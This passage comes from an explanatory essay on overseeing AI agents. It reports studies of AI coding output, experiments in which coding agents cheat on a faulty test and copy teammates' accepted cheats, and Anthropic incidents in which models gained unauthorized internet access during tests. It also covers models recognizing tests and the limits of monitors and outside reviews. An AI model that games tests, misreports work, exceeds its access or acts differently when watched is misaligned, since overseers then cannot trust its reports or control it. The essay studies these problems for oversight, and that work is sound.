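This is good evidence that developers weren't simply splitting their work. The size check is weaker evidence against padding, because AI lets developers add extra lines with almost no effort. The bug fixes are also ambiguous, since they may have repaired faults in the new AI-written code. He and colleagues had no record of which faults the fixes addressed, and they acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code was worth.

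It's also unclear how much of the doubling AI caused. The researchers' main estimate is a gain of 46 percent from developers' own use of AI. Part of that estimate rests on the link between heavy use and high output, but high output could also lead to heavy use. The researchers also tried two methods that compare AI users only with developers who had not started using it yet, which avoids the fault in the older studies of college funding. These gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

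Meanwhile, the load on each of the firm's reviewers doubled, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. The count of merged pull requests reflected none of these changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. That is reassuring about sudden failures, but not about slow damage such as code that nobody understands. A company with an AI support agent should likewise record how many tickets people still check, and how carefully.

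### From code to finished software

A large gap between activity and results can arise without gaming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so the comparison group wasn't already using AI in private.

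With all three generations of AI tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

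Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to human bottlenecks. AI can write code in minutes, but people still have to review it and decide what to publish. Customers also need time to find new apps, so the lack of extra use may not mean the apps are bad. The researchers could measure quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they left out software that companies build for themselves.

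A manager who saw only the 180 percent figure would greatly overestimate the benefit, even though nobody had cheated. In customer support, an AI agent might resolve twice as many tickets while refunds still wait for one person's approval. The overseer would see a wide gap between resolved tickets and satisfied customers, and should look for a bottleneck before suspecting the agent of cheating.

### When agents copy one another

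Companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work, so cheating can spread from one agent to another. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent is one working session of a model and is counted again in each new round. The main results below come from several of these experiments.

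| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, almost always after a rejection. They could see from the cheat what code would pass the faulty test, even when the cheat was labeled as not allowed.

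The label still mattered in another experiment. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96 percent of the time, but only 68 percent when the record included one added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. This is strong evidence that acceptance encourages copying, because nothing else in the record changed.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. Among the other agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. That gap alone wouldn't prove copying, since some problems may lead to more cheating than others, but cheating also rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 percent.

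Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 20 percent copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82 percent copied one already marked as accepted.

Some results were less alarming. When the 256-agent networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all of them used programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but they don't show how often it does so in companies.

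Support agents could face similar conditions if they read a shared file of past tickets. One doubtful case marked "resolved" would be an example for all of them. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For a support desk, that could mean waiting for a sign that the customer's problem is gone. When an audit finds a false resolution, the company should also check the agents that could have read it. Deleting the example from the shared file seems sensible too, although Vaid hasn't tested whether that stops the spread.

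Copying also affects how an auditor should draw the sample. Suppose 2 percent of agents cheat on every ticket and the rest never do. An auditor who reads 150 tickets chosen at random from the whole company has a 95 percent chance of finding cheating. One who picks 15 agents and reads ten tickets from each has only a 26 percent chance, because reading ten tickets from the same agent is no more likely to catch cheating than reading one.

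### Where AI is easier to oversee, and where it is harder

A company can log every message its agent sends and every tool it uses, while a state sees little of what happens in a classroom. Many AI models also write out their reasoning before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that overseers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehavior will still go unnoticed.

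People who oversee AI systems can also run the same cases with and without a target, whereas a state can't repeat an academic year without its funding formula. For example, a support company can replay 1,000 old tickets twice, with the resolution target included in the agent's instructions only once. If the target raises the rate of false resolutions from 2 to 5 percent, the comparison will detect this about 95 percent of the time. The replay needs simulated customers, though, and they may be easier to satisfy than real ones.

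AI agents are harder to oversee because they work and change quickly. If an agent closes 10,000 tickets a day and 2 percent of them are falsely marked as resolved, that makes 200 false resolutions a day, or 6,000 before a monthly audit. Colleges change their practices slowly and separately, whereas one bad update can change every copy of an agent on the same afternoon.

Even complete logs can be hard to use when there are many of them. The AI developer Anthropic had to search its records after its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but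 left out some transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, and then found a fourth incident.

It next scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident had appeared in only one transcript, an auditor reading at random would have needed to read more than half of the 481 million for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Overseers depend on automated searches to find events this rare, but such searches can easily leave out the relevant records, as the first one did.

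Tests are also less informative if a model recognizes them, since it may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A support company should therefore trust random samples of its agent's real work more than staged tickets.

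### Outside reviewers

A company that monitors its own AI has the same conflict of interest as a Florida university whose own auditors check its funding data. An outside reviewer can help. METR, for example, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models.

The October review covered Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher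 risk. Because of examples in the internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An overseer should judge separately how much harm a system can do and whether anyone would notice it. A support agent may do little harm because it can refund no more than $20, even if the company would never notice a false refund. If the company then raises the limit to $2,000, the agent's clean record is very little help in predicting what will happen next.

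METR based its review entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Outside reviewers can also catch plain errors. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In that review too, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate.

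Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much closer access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It said this was to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

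Critics doubt that this arrangement amounts to oversight. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic in public, but they don't show that it has authority Anthropic can't revoke. Florida's board can withhold money from a university with bad data, while METR can only publish what it finds, within the terms Anthropic has agreed to.
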